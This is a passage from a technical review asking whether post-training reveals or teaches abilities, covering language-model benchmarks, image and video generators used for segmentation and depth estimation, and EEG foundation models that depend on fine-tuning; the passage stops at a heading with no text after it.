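Hassid and colleagues reason that if post-training only unlocked existing abilities, models without pre-training would fail completely. Those models succeeded, which shows that the training data can teach these skills. But this doesn't prove that the same training also teaches a pre-trained model, which might learn the same answers mostly by drawing on its pre-training. The learning curves suggest that pre-trained models do draw on it, because they improved much faster in the early stages.

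The models also benefited indirectly from pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two language models pre-trained on large amounts of text, wrote the worked answers. A network that trains on millions of their solutions picks up some of what they learned.

The amount of data may explain why this study and LIMA seem to disagree. The maths dataset has 3,200 times as many examples as LIMA's. LIMA's thousand examples are too few to teach a network English from scratch, let alone competition maths, so the model's success must have depended on pre-training. With millions of examples, fine-tuning could be either revealing abilities or teaching them.

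The new skills were also narrow. Models trained on maths scored close to zero on programming, and vice versa, even with full pre-training. The fully pre-trained 7-billion-weight model scored 0.1 per cent on MATH-500 after training on code, although its base model had reached 61.8 per cent under relaxed scoring. Format may explain some of that drop, since a model trained only to write programs may answer a maths question with a program. Either way, training on one kind of task didn't produce a general ability to follow instructions. FLAN and T0, which were trained on dozens of datasets, did generalise to new kinds of task.

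### Training on the test task

Comparing an assistant with its base model assumes that the base model has had no instruction tuning, which may no longer be true. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that some developers began adding instruction data to pre-training from late 2023. Others chose the mixture of pre-training data that gave the best benchmark scores. The paper calls both practices "training on the test task", which differs from cheating because the model practises the kind of problem in the test rather than the test questions themselves.

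Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, some released before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a maths test. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance.

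Fine-tuning only some of the older models on this data recreated the gap, and those models then led the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the older models removed the gap again.

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions, not greater knowledge. The usual test lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the gap almost disappeared. Two other tests, of science and common sense, showed almost no gap in their usual form, but a gap of 11 to 12 points when rewritten as lettered questions.

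On MMLU, task training mostly revealed knowledge that the older models already had. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because 600,000 maths problems are enough to teach methods as well as a format. The older models scored as well as the newer ones after the same training, but this doesn't show whether they already had the skill or learned it from the new data.

Task training also affects claims that abilities appear suddenly in large models. Before task training, models performed at chance on MMLU up to roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion weights). After the models were trained on 64,000 task examples, their scores began to rise at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which is 17 times smaller. The smaller models had seemed to lack the ability partly because they couldn't handle the test's format.

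### Observations that would separate the two views

If examples in the prompt bring a base model up to the tuned model's score, the base model already had the ability. FLAN's results show this for film reviews and translation. If the base model falls short even with examples, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a few examples may not be enough to make the task clear.

Repeated attempts offer another test. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

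$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.02$ on each independent attempt, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in $k = 100$ attempts. Training that raises $p$ to 0.6 makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

Hassid and colleagues report that on MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 84.2 per cent of the problems within five attempts under relaxed scoring, while the model given supervised training solved 93.6 per cent on its first attempt. Most of the gain there came from solving more consistently the problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. In competition maths, the base model solved only 13.3 per cent within five attempts, while the trained model solved 47.9 per cent on its first. The training either taught new methods or brought out solutions too rare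 to appear in five attempts.

The same test can show whether reinforcement learning extends what a base model can solve. Hassid and colleagues regard pre-training as essential to reinforcement learning because it needs correct answers to reward. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training gives it 32 attempts, it has about a 3 per cent chance of earning any reward. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.003 per cent. Reinforcement learning might still reach new problems gradually, by making rare steps common enough for the model to combine them.

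To demonstrate such an extension, researchers would have to show that the trained model solves problems the base model doesn't solve even in a very large number of attempts. They would also have to check the reasoning, because a model can guess the final answer. Answers in AIME, one of the contests in the competition average, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time.

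Transfer to other tasks can also help show whether an ability came from tuning or pre-training. A skill that appears only on problems close to the tuning data probably came from that data. Pre-training is the likelier source when an ability improves on tasks that tuning left out, as with InstructGPT's answers about code. As a control, training a model from random weights on the same tuning data measures how much that data can teach alone.

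### What "zero-shot" means for a chat assistant

FLAN's developers could call a task unseen because they had removed every similar dataset from tuning. Users of current assistants can rarely be sure a task is unseen. According to Hassid and colleagues, post-training now covers thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and up to hundreds of billions of tokens, as much data as GPT-3 used in its entire pre-training. They describe a cycle in which researchers publish a hard new benchmark, developers build training data that resembles it, and models master it within about a year.

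An assistant that fixes a bug or summarises a contract without examples from the user is zero-shot in one sense. Because these tasks are common, its training probably included the same kind of work, so "zero-shot on new data" is a better description. Showing that it can do a new kind of task requires more detail about its training than most developers publish.

GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, but some of its success on trivia may still have come from training on direct examples of the task. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, the same material that a supervised question-answering system would train on.

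## Do image and video generators give vision the same ability?

The best image generators can now do several vision tasks from a written prompt, much as language models do with text. Without further training, Google's Nano Banana Pro outlines objects in paintings and manga more accurately than systems built for outlining. It is less accurate than those systems on ordinary photographs, and the open generators tested so far are much weaker until someone trains them on many worked examples. Google has not disclosed Nano Banana Pro's training data, so outsiders can't tell which of these tasks are new to it.

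### Answers drawn as pictures

A language model can take on many tasks because the instruction, the input and the answer are all text. Image generators that edit photographs come close to this. They take a photograph and a written instruction and return a new picture, so a user can request any answer that can be drawn. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, write this as two steps:

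$$\hat{y} = G(x, p), \qquad \hat{z} = E(\hat{y})$$

The generator $G$ turns a photograph $x$ and a prompt $p$ into a picture $\hat{y}$. A fixed program $E$ then converts the picture into masks, distances or counts. A generator can give an answer for every pixel, whereas CLIP only scores how well a text matches a whole image.

Most of these generators learn from pictures paired with text, so they are not trained on images alone. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, give the loss for FLUX.2, a family of generators with public weights. Let $z$ be a compressed version of the target picture, $\epsilon$ random noise and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The network $v$ receives a mixture of the two and learns to predict the difference between them:

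$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \lVert v(z_t, t, p, x) - (\epsilon - z) \rVert^2$$

The generator produces a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps (28 in these tests). The loss is the same whether the target is a sunset or a map of distances, so training on vision tasks needs no new prediction head.

Some answers need a code that turns numbers into colours. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, encode a distance of $d$ metres as

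$$f(d) = 1 - (1 + d/10)^{-2}$$

which is 0.17 at 1 metre, 0.75 at 10 metres and 0.94 at 30. The result picks a colour on a fixed path from black to white, and reversing the steps recovers the distance. Three-quarters of the path covers the first ten metres, where precision usually matters most. For counting, Di and colleagues ask the generator to put a red dot on every object, and a program counts the dots.

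### Segmentation by colour

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category. Suppose a user asks a generator to paint the road red, the pavement orange and the cars yellow. The program then assigns each pixel to the category whose colour is nearest:

$$c_i = \arg\min_c \lVert r_i - r_c \rVert$$

Here $r_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ in the generated picture, and $r_c$ is the colour requested for category $c$. Both are lists of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. For a slightly impure red pixel with the values (240, 30, 20), the distances are:

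| Category | Requested colour | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Red (255, 0, 0) | 39 |
| Pavement | Orange (255, 128, 0) | 101 |
| Car | Yellow (255, 255, 0) | 226 |

The pixel counts as road, and all such pixels form the road mask. The method tolerates small errors in colour but can mislabel pixels at edges. Where a car meets the road, the generator may blend yellow and red into orange, which the program labels as a thin strip of pavement. Jadon and colleagues found speckles of this kind along the outlines of objects.

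The usual score is the overlap measure also used for ADE20K. It divides the area the predicted and true masks share by the area they cover together. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Benchmarks average this over categories or images.

Telling apart objects of the same kind is harder, because the user doesn't know in advance how many colours to list. Gabeur and colleagues name only the category and the background colour, have the model give each object a different colour, and then separate the objects with a clustering program.

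### Veo 3

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's video generator Veo 3 without training it further. They gave it an instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it generated an eight-second video. They ran each of 62 tasks, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, 12 times and judged the results themselves. They took any success on a task as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100 per cent as a sign that it was reliable.

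They also measured seven tasks more formally, bringing the total to 18,384 videos. The table gives some of the results when Veo 3 had ten attempts and only the best one counted.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist model |
| Outlining all objects (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image generator |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes (per cent) | 78 | 14 for Veo 2, its predecessor |

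Counting the best of ten attempts makes Veo 3 look more dependable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of 14 per cent per attempt would solve 78 per cent of them within ten attempts. The object-outlining test was also easy, since each of its 50 photographs showed only one to three large objects. Veo 3 did worse than guessing on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape.

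Veo 3's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When it had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and 64 on random patterns. In the outlining task, asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that green screens in the training videos may be the reason.

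The video model may not have solved every task itself, because Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone from the same pictures, could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles, so the video model probably contributed to those.

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable verdict in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF, covers 12 kinds of reasoning, including geometry, physics, and reading charts and medical images. They generated six videos for each prompt and graded them as good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, but it almost always failed on long routes with many turns. It found large, distinct objects but missed small ones in cluttered scenes. When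 it folded flat shapes into solids, the parts were often misaligned or passed through each other. Guo and colleagues also tested Sora 2, Kling and Seedance, and concluded that current video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

These findings are compatible, because Guo and colleagues set harder problems and looked for consistent success. In 2025, a video generator could do many simple visual tasks some of the time, and newer models may do better. Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to a language model that has not yet been instruction-tuned.

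### Vision Banana

Gabeur and colleagues at Google took that next step with an image generator in April 2026. They tuned Nano Banana Pro to draw its answers in fixed formats and called the result Vision Banana. They mixed the vision tasks into the generator's original training data at what they call a very low ratio, so that the model could still generate pictures. They trained it for segmentation on web photographs labelled by other Google models, and for depth on images made with 3D graphics software.

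Vision Banana still generated pictures about as well as the original model. Human raters preferred its pictures in 53.5 per cent of comparisons for new images and 47.8 per cent for edits. The table gives its segmentation scores.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on this dataset | Best system trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes in 19 categories (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
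| Objects from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Objects from an indirect query (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Separate objects of one kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |

The first three rows compare Vision Banana with SAM 3, a specialist segmentation model from Meta. On Cityscapes, Vision Banana scored 4.7 points higher than SAM 3 but 14.3 points lower than SegMan-L, which was trained on that dataset. Language models helped with two of the tests. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each indirect query into a plain description for both Vision Banana and SAM 3. On SA-Co/Gold, a smaller Gemini model first checked whether the object was in the picture.

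Vision Banana also did well at estimating distance. On four datasets, an average of 92.9 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 91.8 per cent for the specialist Depth Anything 3. For this task, it had trained only on computer-generated scenes. One of the researchers also tested it on a phone photo of the Kinkaku-ji temple. The model estimated that one point was 13.71 metres away, compared with 12.87 metres when measured on Google Maps.

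Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer", meaning that Vision Banana never trained on the benchmarks' own training data. But it had trained on the same tasks that they tested (segmentation, distance and surface direction), so the results are zero-shot for new data but not for new tasks. The model may also generalise more broadly by combining two tasks it had practised. In tuning, free-form descriptions appeared only in tasks that asked for a described object, yet it could also colour each crescent-shaped croissant separately while leaving out the other croissants.

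### How much came from the base model?

To measure what tuning added, researchers need the same generator's scores from before tuning. The best comparison comes from ReasonSeg, a benchmark whose queries describe objects indirectly, such as "the place where piano players should sit". Di and colleagues tested Nano Banana Pro without tuning, and Jadon and colleagues tested FLUX.2 Klein 4B before and after tuning.

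| Model | Original queries | Queries rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro, untuned | 70.2 | – |
| Vision Banana | – | 79.3 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, untuned | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Open Vision Banana 4B | 41.2 | 67.9 |

Nano Banana Pro could already do most of this task. It scored 9.1 points below Vision Banana, but tuning doesn't necessarily explain the difference. Di and colleagues used a 500-image sample, their own prompts and a different program for reading the masks, and they did not have the queries rewritten.

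For FLUX.2, the comparison is cleaner and tuning mattered far more. Tuning added 22.7 points on the original queries and 43.8 on the rewritten ones. Rewriting added only 5.6 points before tuning, when the model couldn't yet turn a plain description into a mask. It added 26.7 points afterward, because the tuned model could do that but still had trouble working out what the indirect queries referred to.

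Size may explain part of the gap between the two base models, since Nano Banana Pro is probably much larger than FLUX.2 Klein. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Di and colleagues tested FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion weights, and it scored only 21.8 on ReasonSeg. They ran it in a compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy.

### Is the tuning light?

Gabeur and colleagues describe their tuning as lightweight and argue that it only unlocked what Nano Banana Pro had already learned. They have not published the training data or the implementation, so others can't check how light the tuning was. Even if vision tasks made up only 1 per cent of a run of a billion examples, that would still be 10 million examples.

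The open version was not light by the standards of a linear probe or LoRA. Jadon and colleagues collected 2.1 million training pairs and trained every weight in the main network for 100,000 steps of 192 examples:

$$100{,}000 \times 192 = 19.2 \text{ million}$$

About 72 per cent of these were vision tasks, and the rest preserved the model's ability to make and edit pictures. Training the 4-billion-weight model took about three days on 16 large GPUs. LoRA matched full fine-tuning at estimating distance and surface direction and at editing pictures, but scored about 12 points lower on semantic segmentation.

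Much of this training went into matching colours to categories. Jadon and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes by using the true labels to correct the category of each region that a 9-billion-weight model had drawn. Between 12,500 and 93,000 training steps, the uncorrected score rose from 51.1 to 68.1, while the corrected score rose only from 83.6 to 85.9. The model could therefore separate the regions long before it painted them in the right colours. This doesn't prove that it could do so before tuning, because it had already trained on 2.4 million examples by the first measurement. The correction also inflates the score of a model that breaks a scene into many small pieces, since each piece gets its own correct label.

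A simple fix supports the same explanation. Jadon and colleagues ran the finished model 20 times on each image, assigning different colours to the categories each time, and took a majority vote for every pixel. The Cityscapes score rose from 65.4 to 73.9, higher than Vision Banana's 69.9, while the corrected score hardly changed.

Models don't automatically learn to follow the colours in the prompt. In a smaller experiment, Jadon and colleagues gave each category a fixed colour during training. The model scored 53.9 with those colours but 7.1 when the prompt asked for others. A model trained with random colours scored 51.0 on new combinations.

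Tuning also changed more than the output format. Jadon and colleagues used the 4-billion-weight model's internal features to find the main object in a photograph, a test that doesn't involve generating an image. The share of correct answers rose from 39.3 per cent before tuning to 47.6 per cent after. The low starting scores and the improved features suggest that tuning taught FLUX.2 a good deal, rather than only revealing abilities it already had.

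### Twenty models on eleven benchmarks

In September 2026, Di and colleagues released ProbeGen, a test of how well generators do with a prompt alone. They compared 20 models, including specialists and language models that accept images, on 500 images from each of 11 benchmarks. The table gives segmentation scores for three generators and the best specialist on each test.

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 | FLUX.2-dev | Best specialist |
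|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect queries (ReasonSeg) | 70.2 | 41.6 | 21.8 | 62.5 |
| Paintings (DRAM) | 81.8 | 64.1 | 49.9 | 75.5 |
| Manga (Manga109) | 55.9 | 28.4 | 9.2 | 18.0 |
| Described objects in photographs (RefCOCO) | 70.7 | 56.3 | 31.1 | 79.4 |

On manga, Nano Banana Pro scored three times as high as the best specialist. On ordinary photographs, it trailed a specialist that scored 79.4, but that specialist had been trained on the same dataset. Another specialist, which pairs SAM 3 with a language model, scored 76.1.

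Specialist models had a much larger lead in estimating distance. In indoor scenes, Nano Banana Pro's average error was 12.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for Depth Anything V2. For counting, writing the number worked better than drawing dots. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the number, was off by 4.4 objects on average, while Nano Banana 2, the best of the generators that drew dots, was off by 7.3. But Gemini made more very large mistakes.

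Weak generators failed in two main ways. GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 drew answers in the right style but changed the scene, so their masks no longer lined up with the photograph. One output gave a set of bottle caps new designs. The Seedream models often didn't follow the instruction and returned a stylised or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph. BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Lance also returned little more than filtered copies, even though they were built to both interpret and generate images, so having both abilities is evidently not enough for a model to draw a usable mask.

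More explicit prompts helped some of the weaker models. On 100 RefCOCOg images, GPT-Image-2's score rose from 24.6 to 52.5 when the prompt specified a white object on a black background. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 either way.

Generators are also slow. The open editor Qwen-Image-Edit processed 1.5 images a minute for depth on one GPU, and Depth Anything V2 processed 828.

### Open image editors

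In *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, Liu, Lin and Chen (2026) tested three public editors in May 2026 without tuning them: Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit. Qwen-Image-Edit had the best Cityscapes score, 25.7, even though each prompt listed only the categories present in the image. With the 19 categories merged into seven, the score was 49.5.

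FireRed did much better at estimating which way surfaces face. Its average error on indoor photographs was 17.69 degrees, practically the same as Vision Banana's 17.78. But the researchers did not hold it to one colour code. Three coordinates can be assigned to three colours in 6 ways, and each can point in either direction, which gives

$$6 \times 2^3 = 48$$

possible codes. Liu and colleagues tried all 48 on five labelled images and used the best one for the rest. That is a reasonable way to measure whether the model has captured the shape of a scene, but it needs a few labels and doesn't require the model to follow the code in the prompt. Di and colleagues did specify a code, and none of their generators could do this task reliably.

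The two teams also got very different results from the same version of Qwen-Image-Edit. On indoor photographs from the same collection, Di and colleagues measured an average distance error of 5.6 per cent, while Liu and colleagues measured 17.6 per cent. Both teams rescaled each prediction to fit the true distances, but they used different prompts and processing. Small differences between generators tested in separate studies are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

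### What was in the training data?

Liu and colleagues write that the editors estimated distance without any supervision for it. But Di and colleagues point out that, according to Qwen's technical report, its instruction tuning included examples of distance estimation, so its low error in their tests is closer to a supervised result. They use "zero-shot" only to mean that the tester adds no training, and they say they can't rule out that the proprietary models were trained on similar examples.

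Nano Banana Pro's score of 70.2 on ReasonSeg could come from a general understanding of images or from many masks in its training data. This uncertainty is the most serious doubt about the comparison with language models. Even if nobody deliberately trained the model to produce masks, a large collection of captioned web images may include masks and depth maps from research papers and tutorials, much as GPT-2's web pages included translations.

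Di and colleagues chose manga and paintings partly to address this problem, since few training sets are likely to contain masks for them. The strong results make it unlikely that the model had memorized the answers. But a model that had learned segmentation from photographs might be able to segment drawings too. That would be an impressive result on new data, but it would not show that the model can do a new kind of task.

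The generators' trouble with surface direction fits the idea that practice matters. Surface direction follows from how distance changes across a surface, so a model that can draw accurate distances has most of the information it needs. Di and colleagues suggest that their generators may have had few examples of surface-direction maps in training, or may have failed to follow the colour code.

Outside researchers can't search the training data of Nano Banana Pro or Veo 3 for masks and depth maps the way GPT-2's developers could search its training text for French.

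## Why do brain-signal models still need full fine-tuning?

Brain-signal models still need full fine-tuning mainly because a simple classifier can't extract enough information from their frozen features. In a 2026 benchmark, 30 pre-trained models beat networks trained from scratch on most tasks, but only after fine-tuning. In a controlled test with 2 per cent of the labels, pre-training added almost nothing. Some newer systems can skip fine-tuning on a new dataset, but they either have already trained on labels for the same kind of task or need hundreds of labelled recordings in their input.

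### What makes brain signals hard to transfer

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp with electrodes. Doctors use it to find seizures and score sleep. Researchers use it to build brain-computer interfaces, some of which detect which hand a person imagines moving, a task known as motor imagery. EEG tracks brain activity to the millisecond, but the skull and scalp weaken and blur the signal, and eye movements and muscles add interference.

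Brain recordings differ between people, between sessions with the same person and between devices. Some sleep recordings have two channels, while research equipment can have 128, and a model built for one layout may not accept another. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, could not test the BIOT model on two-channel sleep recordings because it needs voltage differences between many specific pairs of electrodes. Labels are also scarce, since an expert has to score each recording or a volunteer has to perform a known task while wearing the electrodes.

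Altaheri and colleagues found a near-universal need for fine-tuning in their 2025 survey, and NeuroLM also needs supervised tuning, even though one model handles many EEG tasks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EEG-PRIME* that NeuroLM converts EEG into tokens, feeds them to a language model and then goes through instruction tuning on many tasks. This shared supervised run replaces a separate fine-tuning run for each task, so NeuroLM's results don't show that unlabelled recordings are enough.

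### Three benchmarks from 2026

Three papers compare pre-trained EEG models with specialists, which are networks that learn one task from its labels alone. The papers are *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark is called EEG-Arena. The counts of specialists below come from EEG-Arena and include only neural networks.

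| Benchmark | Pre-trained models | Datasets | Tasks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 12 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Lu and colleagues | 10 | 54 | 58 | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | 23 | 57 | 24 |

Liu and colleagues tested the models in two situations. In the first, the models trained on labelled recordings from several people and then classified someone else's. In the second, they trained on a few recordings from the person they would be tested on, using between a hundredth and a twentieth as much data as in the first. The team concludes that linear probes were often insufficient and that specialist models remained competitive on many tasks.

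OmniEEG-Bench shows how much the comparison between pre-trained and specialist models depends on fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, seven of the ten pre-trained models had a better average rank than EEGConformer, the stronger of the two specialists. With frozen encoders and linear probes, only five did. The top-ranked model also changed, from BrainOmni with linear probes to CBraMod after full fine-tuning.

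Lu and colleagues also report "zero-shot" results, but that test is the nearest-neighbour method under another name and needs labelled recordings.

EEG-Arena reports the most favourable results for pre-training. Even after excluding results where a model's pre-training data overlapped with the test dataset, Chen and colleagues found pre-trained models ahead on most tasks. The lead was less clear for bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the difference in voltage between two electrodes. Versions of BIOT had the best average ranks on these recordings, but SleepEEGNet, a model designed for sleep data, finished in the top five most often, partly because it could run on more of the tasks.

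### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of specialists affects the result. OmniEEG-Bench used two general-purpose networks, which are easier to beat than networks designed for sleep, epilepsy or emotion. But this can't explain why EEG-Arena, which has the most specialists, also favours pre-training the most.

The number of pre-trained models may be part of the reason. EEG-Arena includes 30 of them and 25 baselines, including one traditional method. If all 55 were equally good and could attempt every task, a pre-trained model would come first on about 55 per cent of the tasks by chance.

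Average ranks don't have this problem, and they also favoured the pre-trained models. But ranks don't show the size of a lead. A model that wins every task by a tenth of a point gets the same rank as one that wins every task by ten points, so pre-trained models could be ahead on most tasks while specialists remain competitive.

The benchmark results also conflict on whether larger models do better. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to rank better with linear probes. The other two teams found no consistent benefit, and in EEG-Arena, REVE-base had a higher average score than the larger REVE-large model. All three teams compared existing models that also differ in design and training data, so none isolated the effect of size.

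In OmniEEG-Bench, models pre-trained by masked reconstruction did better with linear probes than models pre-trained in other ways. The variance argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since reconstruction favours strong signals whether or not they are useful. But the result is weak evidence against that argument, because it comes from only ten models that also differ in many other ways.

### Pre-training helps most when labels are plentiful

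Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test on ten architectures. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model, then trained an identical network from random weights on the same labelled data. The gain from pre-training, when both have a share $d$ of the labels, is

$$G(d) = \text{score}_{\text{pre-trained}}(d) - \text{score}_{\text{random start}}(d)$$

The score for two-class tasks is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. For other tasks it is F1, which also penalises false alarms.

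The mean gain rose from 0.4 points with 2 per cent of the labels to 8.2 points with all of them. All ten models benefited once they had at least a quarter of the labels.

The EEG models gained least from pre-training when labels were scarce, but few-shot use depends on a large gain in that case. Images can show the opposite pattern. When Bridge and colleagues trained a network to outline pets, pre-training helped most when labelled photographs were scarce. We would expect this if pre-training provides features that the network would otherwise have to learn from labels.

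Chen and colleagues suggest that EEG pre-training produces general features that need many labels before they fit a particular task. The small gain at 2 per cent could also have other causes. In a dataset with 3,000 labelled recordings and four classes, 2 per cent is only 15 recordings per class. If neither network can do much better than guessing with so few, the difference between them has to be small. Full fine-tuning may also damage good features, as Kumar and colleagues found for images, in which case a linear probe might perform better with the same encoder.

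The 8.2-point gain may overstate the practical value of pre-training. Some of these architectures may be hard to train from random weights, and a small specialist model could be a stronger baseline than a large model without pre-training.

In OmniEEG-Bench, most linear probes on frozen features stopped improving after about 5 per cent of the labels on datasets for emotion, neurodegenerative disease and motor imagery. On a sleep dataset, they kept improving gradually. Where probes level off but full fine-tuning continues to gain, fine-tuning is probably using the extra labels to improve the features, which a probe can't change. The two benchmarks used different models and splits, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

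### Fifty times more pre-training data

Better pre-training could reduce the need for labels. Chen and colleagues tested this by pre-training the REVE-base architecture on 600 to 30,000 hours of EEG and then fine-tuning each version. Pre-training on 30,000 hours instead of 600 raised the average score by 6.7 points when training and test recordings came from the same people, and by 4.2 points when they came from different people.

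A fiftyfold increase is about 5.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.2 points for familiar people and 0.7 for new ones. If that trend continued, another 4.2 points for new people would take 1.5 million hours of data. The REVE model, one of the largest efforts so far, used just over 60,000 hours.

The team also measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights $\theta$, relative to their size before fine-tuning:

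$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

As pre-training data grew, this ratio fell and fine-tuning changed the model's output features more, as measured by centred kernel alignment, which Shekhar and colleagues also used on masked autoencoders. Most of the change was in the last layers when there was less pre-training data, but with 15,000 hours or more it spread into the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same.

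More pre-training therefore seems to have let small weight changes reorganise the network more thoroughly, but it didn't produce output features that were ready to use. The fall in the ratio is limited evidence, because the ratio would also fall if more pre-training simply made the weights larger.

### Features that identify the dataset

Frozen EEG features contain a lot of information about where a recording came from. Zare trained linear probes on five frozen encoders to tell which of two dementia datasets a recording belonged to. One dataset had recordings of 88 people, and the other, CAUEEG, had 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The probes separated the datasets perfectly for all five encoders, with an area under the curve of 1.000. When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, the scores fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

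The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in equipment, processing, population and diagnoses. Part of it may simply be scale, since Zare standardised the amplitudes in the first dataset but gave the encoders the CAUEEG recordings in volts, where EEG values are tiny. For REVE, however, the score stayed above 0.999 after Zare rescaled every segment and limited both datasets to the same frequencies. REVE also perfectly separated two Western datasets.

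Features that identify a dataset can still contain information about disease, but without adaptation they could make comparisons across hospitals unreliable. A patient's nearest neighbours may be people recorded on the same equipment rather than people with the same condition.

Zare also tested how well the features work for diagnosis within a dataset. The table gives the area under the curve for two tasks. The simple features are hand-designed quantities such as the share of power in each frequency band.

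| Features | Seizure or not | Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| REVE, pre-trained | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| REVE, random weights | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On CAUEEG, all five encoders did worse than the simple features. The best encoder, BIOT, scored 0.68, and REVE did worse than a copy with random weights. The unscaled input may have put the encoders at a disadvantage, since the simple features are shares of power, which are the same in volts as in any other unit.

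Pre-training clearly helped REVE detect seizures. REVE scored 5.4 points higher than the strongest hand-designed alternative, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2, so it is unclear whether REVE is better.

### Class names as text

Some EEG papers call a model zero-shot when it has had ordinary supervised training and is then tested on the same task with new people. Baimam Boukar, Fonya and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding*, fully fine-tuned a pre-trained model to predict reaction times. Its normalised error on validation data from new people was 0.98, compared with 1.0 for always guessing the average, so it explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in reaction times.

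EEG-PRIME makes a stronger attempt, using text in place of a fixed list of outputs. Its encoder first learns by masked reconstruction from about 1,150 hours of unlabelled EEG. Zhang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a second network on labelled recordings to place each one close to the text vector of its class name, such as "left hand". The second network also receives an instruction that states the task and the possible answers. To classify a new recording, EEG-PRIME picks the class name with the nearest text vector, much as CLIP does for a photograph.

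The team tested EEG-PRIME without further training on two motor-imagery datasets it had never seen. One covered 60 people and the other nine, after the team excluded a tenth person known to be unable to use such interfaces. They describe the balanced accuracy as comparable to that of models calibrated on data from the same session. That would be valuable in practice because users often find calibration slow. But eight of the training datasets also involved motor imagery, so the test was zero-shot on new data but not on a new task.

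EEG-PRIME was fine-tuned on each of the other 16 datasets before being tested on it. It averaged 73.7 per cent on the eight motor-imagery datasets, compared with 68.9 for CBraMod. On five emotion datasets it led only narrowly, by 49.9 to 49.7.

Text labels are less useful here than in CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned images, but people don't caption brain recordings, so EEG-PRIME learned to link signals to words from the class names in its labelled datasets. A user could type "humming a tune" as a new class, and the text encoder would produce a vector for it, but the model hasn't been trained to connect those words to a signal.

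### Labelled recordings as context

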